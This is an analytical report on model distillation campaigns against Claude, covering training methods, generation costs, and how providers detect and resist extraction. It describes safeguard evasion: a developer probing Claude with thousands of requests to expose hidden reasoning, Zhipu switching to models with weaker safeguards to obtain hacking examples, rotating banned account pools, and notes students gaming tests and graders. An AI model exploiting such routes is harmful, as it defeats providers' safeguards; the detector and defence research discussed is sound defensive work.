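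The student then trains on correct solutions to a problem that the teacher usually gets wrong, and may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher. But the chance of getting at least one correct solution from the teacher falls quickly as problems get harder. With the same 16 attempts, it is 15 percent for a teacher that succeeds one time in a hundred, and 1.6 percent for one that succeeds one time in a thousand.

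Reinforcement learning can take the student further. In a common form of the method, the student makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training run compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

advantage = r − average r

If 2 of 16 attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.125. The successes get an advantage of 0.875 and become more likely, while the failures get −0.125 and become less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem. A few solutions from a teacher can therefore be very valuable if they take the student from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally, because the student can then improve without the teacher. Lambert describes a rough sequence in which developers start with SFT on distilled examples, then generate and filter more data, then do extensive reinforcement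 learning.

Recent open-weight models suggest that the later stages of training can add a lot. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and said that "every gain comes from post-training". Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model likewise has the same base as K3 but had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Post-training can include new data from a closed model, and the American agencies accuse both companies of collecting it, so these gains aren't clean evidence that the students surpassed their teachers. Inkling is a slightly better example, since it scored just above Kimi K2.5, one of its known teachers, on a bug-fixing test.

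The method depends on a good way to check answers. Maths answers and software tests provide one, and so do many hacking tasks, because an attack either works or doesn't. Even then, a student model can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Lambert thinks it is very hard to produce problems that are difficult enough for current models and can't be gamed this way.

Trial and error works much less well for tasks where nobody can write a reliable check. One example is designing an informative experiment, where Epoch found that even the best closed models fell short. A developer can have another model grade the attempts, but the student may then learn to get high grades without doing the task well. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn facts. A student that has never come across the boiling point of an obscure compound won't find it by reasoning for longer.

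Using a closed model as the grader also has practical problems. A large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, and Lambert argues that grading them with a model like Claude Fable through an API would be extremely expensive and probably too slow. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have had much effect. Brand says the grader should ideally run on or very near the chips used for training. Developers therefore already have good reasons to do this part of the work in-house, which is also where a student model is most likely to surpass its teacher.

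### Learning from Claude through Kimi

If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's outputs, as the White House alleges and Moonshot denies, anyone who downloads K3 can train a model on its outputs and so learn indirectly from Claude's, and Anthropic can't detect it. They would also get K3's complete reasoning traces, whereas Anthropic's customers don't get Claude's.

The second student would probably get less than the first. If each round passed on 82 percent of some advantage, as SFT did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the second student would get about 67 percent (0.82 × 0.82). This is only an illustration, because K3 also learned from Moonshot's own data and reinforcement learning, and it could have improved on some of what it took from Claude while losing the rest.

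Outsiders cannot measure the real figure. As with Inkling, measuring even the first step, from Claude to a Chinese model, would require retraining the student without the distilled data. According to CNAS, outsiders have neither the data nor the original model, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A small-scale version would be far cheaper. Researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on Claude's outputs, then use each copy to teach a new student and compare the two students. CNAS recommends controlled experiments on distillation, though not this specific one, and warns that the results may not carry over to large models.

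Test scores are poor evidence of whether a model was distilled. CNAS notes that Chinese models are closer to American ones on software and science than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern if some skills are easier to extract than others, but the pattern would also appear if developers cared more about useful skills than about puzzles.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak hacking scores as support for the allegation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a dataset distilled from Claude would rarely include answers to them, and K3 could have picked up Claude's general skills without its hacking skills. If so, indirect distillation would pass on only what the closed provider had allowed its model to output.

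The scores are weak support, though, because a developer that had never used Claude and hadn't focused on hacking would get the same result. A missing skill can also appear later. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities as "emergent" in August, and by late October Epoch had used the model to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The release dates cast doubt on the White House's specific claim about Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left Moonshot only about five weeks to collect responses and train on them. Lambert thinks training on Fable's responses probably had no effect on K3. Older Claude models could have influenced K3, and Fable could have contributed to K3.1 Pro.

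Lambert and Brand argue that if distillation were the main reason for the success of models like K3 and GLM-5.2, other developers could easily catch up by distilling those models in turn. They don't expect SFT alone to achieve this, so recovering anything K3 may have learned from Claude would take more than a large set of K3's answers.

### Whether strong open weights will keep coming

Restrictions on open weights would affect only future models, not the copies people already have. If no better open-weight model appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 93 days on 3 December 2026 to 458 days a year later. Developers could still use it as a teacher for skills it already has, and train the student models further with reinforcement learning.

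The American government has considered restricting open-weight models. In July, Lambert wrote in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that the most likely measure was a ban or an indefinite delay on those clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. By September, according to Mozilla, the government had debated a ban and decided against it. Amazon has since released Ergo. An American ban would not stop developers elsewhere from downloading Chinese models. Lambert argues that only a global agreement could limit the capabilities of open models, and that governments aren't close to one.

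China matters more to the supply, since its companies make the strongest open-weight models. Lambert reports that Xi Jinping committed in a July speech to openness as a strategy, and that Alibaba announced its next big Qwen model would be open-weight. There have also been reports of Chinese discussions about limiting overseas access. The export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases. The exemption protects models people can already download better than future ones, which aren't public until their developers release them.

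Developers may also hold back their own models. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August to finish safety work. Moonshot went further, according to Maier, and deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. AISI says people with the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse, but a weakened skill has to be taught again. A developer who wanted to distill hacking skills from K3.1 Pro would therefore first have to train it to hack better.

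Rising training costs could have the same effect as regulation. Lambert had expected them to widen the gap, but thinks it has been narrowing. Lambert and Brand suggest several reasons, including that open-weight developers have gained access to more chips, some of them smuggled or used abroad, and serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. A Moonshot engineer gave Lambert the simpler explanation that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier.

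## How much training data self-hosted models can produce, and at what cost

A developer that hosts the teacher model itself needs its own chips, whereas one that distils through an API uses the provider's. Advanced chips are scarce, especially in China, but generating as much text as the reported campaigns collected would take little computing time. Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected over 16 million exchanges from Claude, and a hundred machines with older chips could generate that much text in one to three days.

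The estimate comes from a short formula:

machine-days = T / (k × R)

T is the number of tokens the developer wants to train on. k is the fraction of the teacher's output that the developer keeps after filtering. R is the number of tokens one machine generates in a day, which is its tokens per second times 86,400. A "machine" is a server with eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, and one machine-day is 8 × 24 = 192 GPU-hours.

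### How fast a machine writes

In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that each machine serving its V3 and R1 models to customers generated about 14,800 tokens a second, or about 1.28 billion a day. The machines used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market.

The rate of 1.28 billion tokens applies only to machines that were generating answers, while others were processing prompts. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's models generated 168 billion tokens in 24 hours. DeepSeek had about 227 machines running on average, so the whole fleet generated about 0.74 billion tokens per machine. Some of that capacity went to processing the 608 billion tokens of input that customers sent that day. A developer collecting maths solutions sends short prompts and gets long answers, so its rate should be closer to 1.28 billion.

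Free software can reach similar speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 tokens a second per machine on H100s. The open-source project vLLM reports 17,600 per machine (2,200 per chip) on the slightly newer H200. Nvidia got only about 10,000 from an H200 machine in September 2025, so speed depends heavily on the setup.

Newer chips are several times faster. In the April 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia lists 58,582 tokens a second for DeepSeek-R1 on eight B200 chips and 70,326 on eight B300s. In these tests, the machine has all the prompts from the start and no user is waiting for an answer, as when a developer generates training data.

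For DeepSeek V4 Pro, R1's successor, SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports 2,178 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 30 tokens a second. That count includes the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers, so a machine wrote only about 1,900 answer tokens a second. The highest rate SemiAnalysis measured works out to about 52,700 per machine. The rates differ so much because a machine that handles more requests at once writes each answer more slowly but produces more text in total. A developer generating data can tolerate slow answers, so the higher figure is the better guide, although SemiAnalysis doesn't say how slow the answers were at that rate. The lower figure is also doubtful, because the same source gives a higher total at 75 tokens a second per user than at 30.

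The choice of teacher model matters as much as the choice of chip. According to Epoch AI, R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for each token, and Nvidia's result for it is only 1,350 tokens a second on eight B200s. Part of the difference from R1 is due to longer prompts in the Llama test.

| Source and date | Model | Machine | Tokens written per second | Billions per day |
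|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | V3 and R1 | 8 H800s | 14,800 | 1.28 |
| LMSYS, May 2025 | DeepSeek | 8 H100s | 22,300 | 1.93 |
| Nvidia, September 2025 | R1 | 8 H200s | About 10,000 | 0.87 |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | R1 | 8 B200s | 58,582 | 5.06 |
| Nvidia, April 2026 | R1 | 8 B300s | 70,326 | 6.08 |
| SemiAnalysis, August 2026 | V4 Pro | 8 B200s | About 1,900 to 52,700 | 0.17 to 4.6 |
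| Nvidia, April 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8 B200s | 1,350 | 0.12 |

### Matching the campaigns against Claude

In Interconnects, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At DeepSeek's 2025 speed, and with k set to 1, that comes to

150 / 1.28 ≈ 117 machine-days, or 400 / 1.28 ≈ 313 machine-days.

Setting k to 1 is fair here because Lambert's range covers everything the two companies allegedly collected, including anything they later threw away.

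The job would take about 22,500 to 60,000 GPU-hours. At GMI Cloud's listed rental price of $2.00 an hour for an H100, that would cost between $45,000 and $120,000. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median of $1.60 an hour for a group of chips that includes the H100.

On B200s, the same job takes 30 to 79 machine-days. Prices for these chips vary more. GMI Cloud lists them at $4.00 an hour, while Sarı's median for the newest generation is $5.45. At the higher price, the job costs about $31,000 to $83,000.

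DeepSeek's actual output provides a check that doesn't depend on a benchmark. If its models wrote 168 billion tokens for customers in one day, the same machines could have matched both campaigns in one to two and a half days. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek moves machines to research and training at night, when fewer customers use them.

Applying Lambert's assumption to the other campaigns gives the following estimates.

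| Campaign | Estimated tokens (billions) | Machine-days on H800s | Machine-days on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.5 to 3.8 | 1 to 3 | Under 1 |
| Unnamed actor, against Gemini | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 | Under 1 |
| Moonshot | 34 to 85 | 27 to 66 | 7 to 17 |
| MiniMax | 130 to 325 | 102 to 254 | 26 to 64 |
| Alibaba | 288 to 720 | 225 to 563 | 57 to 142 |

Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days. To generate as much text in that time with a self-hosted model, Alibaba would have needed between 5 and 13 machines with H800s.

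All these token counts depend on Lambert's guess about the length of an exchange, which CNAS also used for the Gemini campaign. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates only 100 billion tokens for MiniMax, using Lambert's lower estimate of length and a rounder count of 10 million exchanges. DeepSeek's exchanges may have been much shorter, since DeepSeek used some only to have Claude grade answers.

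The estimate of 313 machine-days may also be too high, because the formula treats every token as one the teacher wrote. When a model works on a program, many of the tokens are code it reads, and reading is faster than writing. Each of DeepSeek's machines read about 73,700 tokens a second. If 300 of the 400 billion tokens were input, reading them would take 47 machine-days and writing the rest would take 78, for a total of 125.

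### What a finished dataset costs

DeepSeek-R1's SFT dataset would take much less compute to generate. Epoch AI first estimated its size at 6.4 billion tokens, assuming about 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each. One H800 machine could generate that many tokens in five days for around $1,900. But DeepSeek has since reported an average of about 5,400 tokens per example, which gives a total of 4.3 billion, and Epoch AI now uses a figure of around 4 billion.

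DeepSeek also reported the computing time it used to create this dataset, so the formula can be tested. With nothing discarded, the formula gives about 650 GPU-hours for 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 5,000, nearly eight times as much. It sampled several solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and then removed those that mixed languages or were hard to read. It also used V3 to judge some of the answers. The 5,000 hours include this judging and any idle time as well as the discarded text, so the real value of k is probably somewhat higher than one in eight.

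The whole dataset cost about $10,000 at $2.00 per GPU-hour. At the same rate of wasted computing time, a developer that wanted to keep 150 to 400 billion tokens would need roughly 180,000 to 480,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $360,000 to $960,000.

Failed experiments can raise the cost. Lambert says that the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, along with Azure cloud credits, for synthetic data. Generating Olmo 3's 20 billion SFT tokens at DeepSeek's speed would take only about 3,000 GPU-hours. Lambert doesn't break the total down, and it may include pretraining data or runs with slow models, but the gap suggests that the size of a final dataset is not a reliable measure of the computing used to produce it.

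### A trillion tokens for pretraining

Several projects have published measurements of the computing time they used to generate pretraining data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compare four of them in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a study led by the AI company Hugging Face. In their own project, FinePhrase, a small model rewrote web pages as tables, maths problems, tutorials, and lists of questions and answers.

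| Project | Teacher | Tokens written | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trillion tokens | Cost per trillion at $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | 14,700 | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 80 billion | 4,000 | 50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | Over 10,000 | Over 400,000 | Over $800,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | 352,000 | 880,000 | $1.8 million |

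A trillion tokens therefore takes about 160 machine-days with the smallest teacher and 4,600 with the largest.

REWIRE is the most useful comparison with the Claude campaigns because its 400 billion tokens match the top of Lambert's range. It took about six times as many GPU-hours as the formula gives for DeepSeek's models. Llama 3.3 70B is much smaller than R1, but it uses nearly twice as many parameters for each token, and the project's software was presumably slower than DeepSeek's. Even so, 352,000 GPU-hours would cost about $700,000, which any of the accused companies could afford.

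Niklaus and colleagues also found that a bigger teacher was rarely worth the money for this kind of data. They trained small models on web pages that different versions of Google's Gemma 3 had turned into maths problems. The student of the 1-billion-parameter version averaged 15.3 on a set of tests, compared with 14.8 for the student of the 27-billion version. Teachers with 12 or 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much computing time. But a model rewriting a web page can take the facts from the page, so this result is weak evidence about teachers that have to solve hard problems.

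The experiments behind FinePhrase took far more computing time than generating the dataset. According to Buteau, the team generated over a trillion tokens for these experiments, using more than 100,000 H100-hours. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a larger commercial effort, which produced more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity models of the American company Arcee AI. At the rates in the table, generating those tokens would cost between $600,000 and $18 million.

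### Very large teachers

The best open-weight teachers cost much more to run than R1. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans AI, a company that hosts the model. A machine with eight B200s has slightly less memory than that, so K3 needs two such machines or one with B300s. GMI Cloud says that Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs for serving customers.

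Two tests by SemiAnalysis give a rough idea of the difference in speed. Both used the same kind of coding traffic and counted tokens read as well as tokens written. *Running Kimi K3 on MI355X* reports a peak of 4,555 tokens a second per AMD chip, while *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 97,619 per Nvidia chip, about 21 times as many. The K3 test took place only five weeks after the model's release, so better software may since have narrowed the gap.

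If K3 generates tokens 20 times more slowly than R1 on B300s, a machine produces about 0.3 billion tokens a day. Generating 150 to 400 billion tokens then takes around 490 to 1,320 machine-days, which costs $0.5 million to $1.4 million at Sarı's median price. With DeepSeek's rate of waste, the cost rises to between $4 million and $11 million. Self-hosted generation is no longer cheap at that point, but the cost is still small for a company that trains models of this size.

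### Long tasks and software environments

Agentic data is harder to price because nobody seems to have published a measured cost per example. SemiAnalysis describes real agentic work as involving many turns and tool calls, with the model repeatedly returning to text it has already processed.

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to fix a bug. At each step it writes 500 tokens and receives 1,500 tokens of output from the program it is working on. Writing all 25,000 tokens takes 1.7 seconds of an H800 machine's time at DeepSeek's speed. The model also needs the whole history so far at every step. If the machine processed that history from scratch each time, it would read about 2.5 million tokens in total, which would take another 33 seconds. If it stored the processed history in a cache, it would read only the new program output, about 75,000 tokens, in one second.

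At $16 an hour for the machine, an attempt costs about 1 cent with a perfect cache and 16 cents without one. Both figures are underestimates, because models write more slowly as the history grows, and storing long histories takes up memory that could be used for other requests.

The teacher's success rate has a much larger effect on cost. If half of the attempts succeed, 100,000 good examples cost about $2,400 with the cache. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, they cost $120,000 with the cache and about $1.6 million without it.

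Each attempt also needs its own environment, a working copy of the software that usually runs on CPUs. An attempt spends most of its time waiting for programs to install, run and finish their tests. At an assumed price of 10 cents an hour, the environment for a half-hour attempt costs 5 cents. That is several times what the model costs with a good cache, so a budget that covers only GPUs would leave out most of the total.

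Someone also has to build these environments and write the tasks, which Lambert considers the harder part. Lambert says SFT datasets have typically contained about a million prompts. One 20,000-token response to each would total 20 billion tokens, which a single H800 machine could generate in 16 days. A developer with a few dozen machines could therefore run out of good prompts long before it ran out of computing time. A distiller using Claude through an API has the same problem, although it can ask Claude to invent some of the tasks, as Zhipu allegedly did.

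### Using an API to save chips

CNAS argues that distillation through an API lets Chinese developers conserve their limited computing power, because the model they query runs on American infrastructure. Lambert makes a similar argument and adds that accessing banned APIs is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of GPUs and setting them up.

For large developers, the saving looks small. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining DeepSeek V3 took about 2.66 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Generating 400 billion tokens with a model like R1 would take about 2 percent of that, or 29 hours on the same cluster. If the developer wasted as much as DeepSeek did, it would take 18 percent, or ten days. That is a significant amount of compute, but a company would not have to set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to avoid using it.

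An API also can't do the most expensive part of post-training. In reinforcement learning, the student has to make its own attempts, and Lambert says that generating them accounts for most of the computing cost. DeepSeek's figures for R1 fit this. It reported 147,000 H800-hours for creating the SFT data and running reinforcement learning, and the SFT data took 5,000 of them, or about 3 percent.

Distillation can save far more than the cost of running the teacher, because the student benefits from the computing power used to train the teacher. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this lets a company come close to the best models' abilities with several times less computing power. This could matter a great deal to MiniMax and Zhipu, whose combined spending on computing in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. But a downloaded teacher brings the same kind of benefit, and part of Epoch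 AI's evidence comes from the small Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, an open-weight teacher.

The argument about scarce chips is stronger for a developer that wants to use the largest models. With K3 as the teacher and DeepSeek's rate of waste, 400 billion tokens would take about 2 million hours on B300s, and few developers could spare that much time on new chips. Developers with older chips may not be able to use K3 at all. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that Nvidia's H100 and H200 generation struggled to run it. For a Chinese company whose best chips are H800s, which belong to that generation, an API gives access to better chips as well as more of them.

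It's also stronger for small developers. Lambert notes that a large cluster requires a big financial commitment, while an API charges only for what the customer uses. Renting a cluster isn't always possible. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent one in 2026 to buying drugs. But an API costs more per token. GMI Cloud gives K3's list price as $15 per million output tokens, so 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost $2.3 million to $6 million, over four times the estimate for running K3 on rented machines without waste.

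A shortage of chips can explain why a developer uses someone else's servers, but not why it chooses a closed model. As K3's own API shows, the developer could also pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model, which would provide just as much outside computing power as Claude does without breaking Anthropic's rules.

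## What detection at the API implies about generation elsewhere

API providers have shown that they can catch some large distillation campaigns. The published evidence does not support the much stronger claim that they catch most of them, or the separate claim that an outside verifier could detect data generation wherever it happens.

### What providers have caught and missed

In its September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. With the smaller figures for Zhipu and Xiaomi, the total is about 190 million. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations and defended distillation as common practice. Even if Anthropic blamed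 the wrong company in some cases, it clearly noticed coordinated traffic on a huge scale.

Nobody knows how much traffic Anthropic missed. It had earlier reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, so at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges were not in that report. Either the campaign sped up after that or Anthropic recognised much of the traffic only later. The campaign plausibly sped up, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than four times the earlier average. If so, detection didn't stop it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

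Some data is collected from ordinary use, which doesn't look like a campaign. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime, which brings the number of publicly named developers to eight. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had logged the conversations of people asking Claude their own questions through other companies' apps.

Anthropic doesn't say how it found out, but SenseTime also had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs, which may have given it away. A developer who generates data with an open-weight model could make the same mistake by asking Claude to write the scripts. An API provider might then learn about self-hosted generation, but only because the developer was careless.

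Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many developers nobody has caught. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch one sample, mark and release it, then see how many marked animals turn up in a second sample. Anthropic's September report names seven developers and the American agencies' advisory names six, with five on both lists, so the estimate is

N = (7 × 6) / 5 = 8.4

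The lists contain eight different names, which would mean they missed almost nobody. But the method assumes that the two samples are independent, and the agencies may well have got names from Anthropic. Anthropic and the agencies were also both looking for Chinese companies. A small developer that distils quietly, or an American one, is unlikely to be on either list. The estimate counts developers rather than data, so a company that hid nine tenths of its requests would still count as caught.

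A provider could measure its detection rate directly by hiring people to run test campaigns without telling its investigators. CNAS recommends that companies jointly commission such tests, but no provider appears to have published a result.

### Experiments with detectors and defences

Academic researchers have tested detectors on public data. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, turn each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare 1,500 incoming queries with batches of ordinary ones from the past. They measure the difference with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

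MMD² = average similarity within the ordinary batch + average similarity within the incoming batch − 2 × average similarity between the two batches

If both batches contain the same mix of queries, MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the ordinary batch, 0.70 within the incoming batch (because its queries concentrate on a few skills) and 0.55 between the two. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20. The detector raises an alarm if this value is higher than 95 percent of those from comparing ordinary batches with each other.

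Liu and colleagues tried this on 14 pairings of extraction queries with normal ones.

| Share of the batch that came from a distiller | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector raised far fewer false alarms than the six older methods in the same test, which matters because most traffic is legitimate. Suppose that in one batch out of every thousand, 10 percent of the queries are for distillation. Out of a million batches, the detector would correctly flag about 940 and wrongly flag about 3,000, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. The provider would need account and payment data to tell the real alarms from the false ones.

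The detector also needs a clean sample of past traffic for comparison. When 5 percent of that sample came from distillers, the detector flagged 63 percent of innocent batches. A provider that had overlooked a long campaign could therefore have trouble detecting the next one. The queries in the test were also simpler than those in the campaigns against Claude. Many were medical questions or passages from Wikipedia, while the alleged distillers mostly targeted coding and tool use.

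Using real chat logs, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) caught simple campaigns spread over many accounts in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, but found no usable detector when the distiller's accounts were a small share of the total. The method flags groups of accounts whose topics shift together, including those of a customer merely testing a model from several accounts.

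Providers can also alter their models' answers to make training on them less effective. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of doing this. Qwen3-14B answered 10,000 prompts in maths, programming and general conversation. Jiang altered the answers in each of the nine ways, trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set, and scored the altered answers to see how much worse they would be for ordinary customers.

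| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's programming score | Maths score of the answers customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60 |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that hurt the student's performance much, and it did so only in maths. It also made the service nearly useless for maths, since the score for answers given to customers fell from 78.4 to 12.6. The test used one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family, so results might differ for other pairs.

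Summarising the reasoning is a milder option. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Without the student's score before training, it's impossible to tell whether the summaries removed most of the benefit or only a little.

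All these methods depend on controlling the server. Liu and Khilar start from the text of the queries, and Jiang changes the answers before the customer receives them. Jiang uses Qwen3-14B as a stand-in for a closed model, but it is open-weight, so a real distiller could download it and collect the unaltered answers.

### One count, many possible totals

If closed APIs account for a share s of data generation, and providers detect a fraction d of that share, then they detect s × d of all generation. Very different values of s and d can give the same product.

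| | Mostly closed APIs | Mostly self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Share that uses closed APIs (s) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Fraction of that which providers catch (d) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Detected share of all generation (s × d) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Undetected use of closed APIs | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Self-hosted generation | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Better monitoring by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could uncover most undetected distillation if developers mostly use closed APIs. But if developers mostly host their own teacher models, even perfect monitoring would raise the detected share only from 18 to 20 percent.

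In practice, nobody knows even the 0.18, because calculating it requires the total amount of generation. Providers publish a count, D = d × C, where C is the number of exchanges that distillers have with closed models. Suppose that a good test showed d to be 0.5. The 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report would then imply that C was 380 million. But the share that uses closed APIs is

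s = C / (C + H)

where H is the amount of self-hosted generation in the same units. If H is zero, s is 100 percent. If H is 3.4 billion, s is about 10 percent. Anthropic would report 190 million either way, because self-hosted generation adds nothing to D, however much of it there is. A count of detections therefore sets a minimum for distillation from closed models, but neither a minimum nor a maximum for self-hosted generation.

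### Why developers went to Claude when other teachers were free

The developers' own choices are the best reason to think that the record is informative. They could have used open-weight teachers for free, and several of them make such models themselves. Instead, they allegedly paid for access through thousands of fraudulent accounts and risked public accusations and American sanctions. CNAS argues that these are capable companies in a very competitive market, so distilling would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. By the same logic, they probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if a downloaded model had served them equally well.

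Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. This adds to the argument, because MiniMax evidently cared which model generated its data and wanted the latest one.

But the risks may have been smaller than they look. According to CNAS, the reseller CloseAI lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. A developer that buys access from such a reseller pays somewhat more, and the reseller deals with the bans.

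Lambert's rival explanation in Interconnects is that the developers wanted more computing power. The costs of self-hosting make this less convincing for large developers. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens at the lengths Lambert assumes. With a model like DeepSeek-R1, 13 to 32 machines with H800 chips could generate that much text in three months, and Alibaba is a major cloud company.

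Some of what Anthropic observed does fit a chip shortage. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Anthropic and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. A company short of chips might do this, but Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with customers it selected because they used coding tools such as Claude Code. That looks more like an interest in Claude's coding, although coding sessions are also among the most compute-intensive to serve.

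The distillers' efforts to get Claude's hidden reasoning are harder to explain as a search for computing power. According to Anthropic, one developer sent over 12,000 test requests to find out what would make Claude reveal this reasoning. A developer that needed only computing power could have avoided this work by paying a host to run an open-weight model.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect examples of hacking from Claude Fable, but Anthropic's safeguards repeatedly interfered. Zhipu then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. It wanted a particular skill in which open-weight models were well behind.

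Price may also have played a part. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Some of the traffic may therefore have occurred because shared subscriptions were cheaper than open-weight hosting.

The explanations based on skills and computing power predict different reactions to the same events.

| Event | Developer wants the closed model's skills | Developer wants computing power |
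|---|---|---|
| A provider releases a better model at the same price | Moves to it quickly | Has little reason to move |
| An open-weight model catches up in one skill | Stops using the closed model for that skill | Continues, because running the new model takes chips |
| The developer gets many more chips | Continues | Uses the API less |
| A host offers an open-weight model more cheaply | Stays with the closed model | Switches to the host |

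MiniMax's move fits the prediction about skills in the first row. This is modest evidence, because changing models on an API takes very little effort, and more than half of MiniMax's traffic stayed where it was. Testing the predictions in the other rows would require data that nobody has published. Anthropic could compare Moonshot's requests for each skill before and after the release of Kimi K3 in July. Hosting companies could check whether the same developers were also paying them for open-weight models. Only the developers could say how their API use changed as they acquired chips.

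The available evidence suggests that the wish for Claude's skills explains more than the need for computing power, at least for coding agents and hacking. That could change. In February, Lambert judged that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, but expected its advantage to shrink within months, as it already had in maths.

However, a developer that wants Claude for some of its training data may still generate most of it with other models. It could generate 95 percent on its own servers with Qwen and get the hardest 5 percent from Claude. Anthropic would see the same requests if Claude were the developer's only teacher. The American agencies call distillation of American models the core of these companies' strategy, while Lambert doubts that it is crucial even to their post-training. Settling this disagreement would require a breakdown of a developer's training data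 by teacher, and none of the accused companies has published a complete one.

### When detections fall

Detections should fall as providers tighten their defences. The 90 to 99 percent cut that Anthropic reported in October was in reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). 许 adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

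If these figures are right, distillers are getting far less of Claude's reasoning. But they may have replaced Claude with another teacher, which is called displacement, so they aren't necessarily training on less model-generated data.

Suppose a developer generates 100 units of data, 60 with Claude and 40 with an open-weight model on its own machines. Anthropic detects half of the Claude data, or 30 units. New defences then cut the developer's use of Claude to 6 units, of which Anthropic detects 3.

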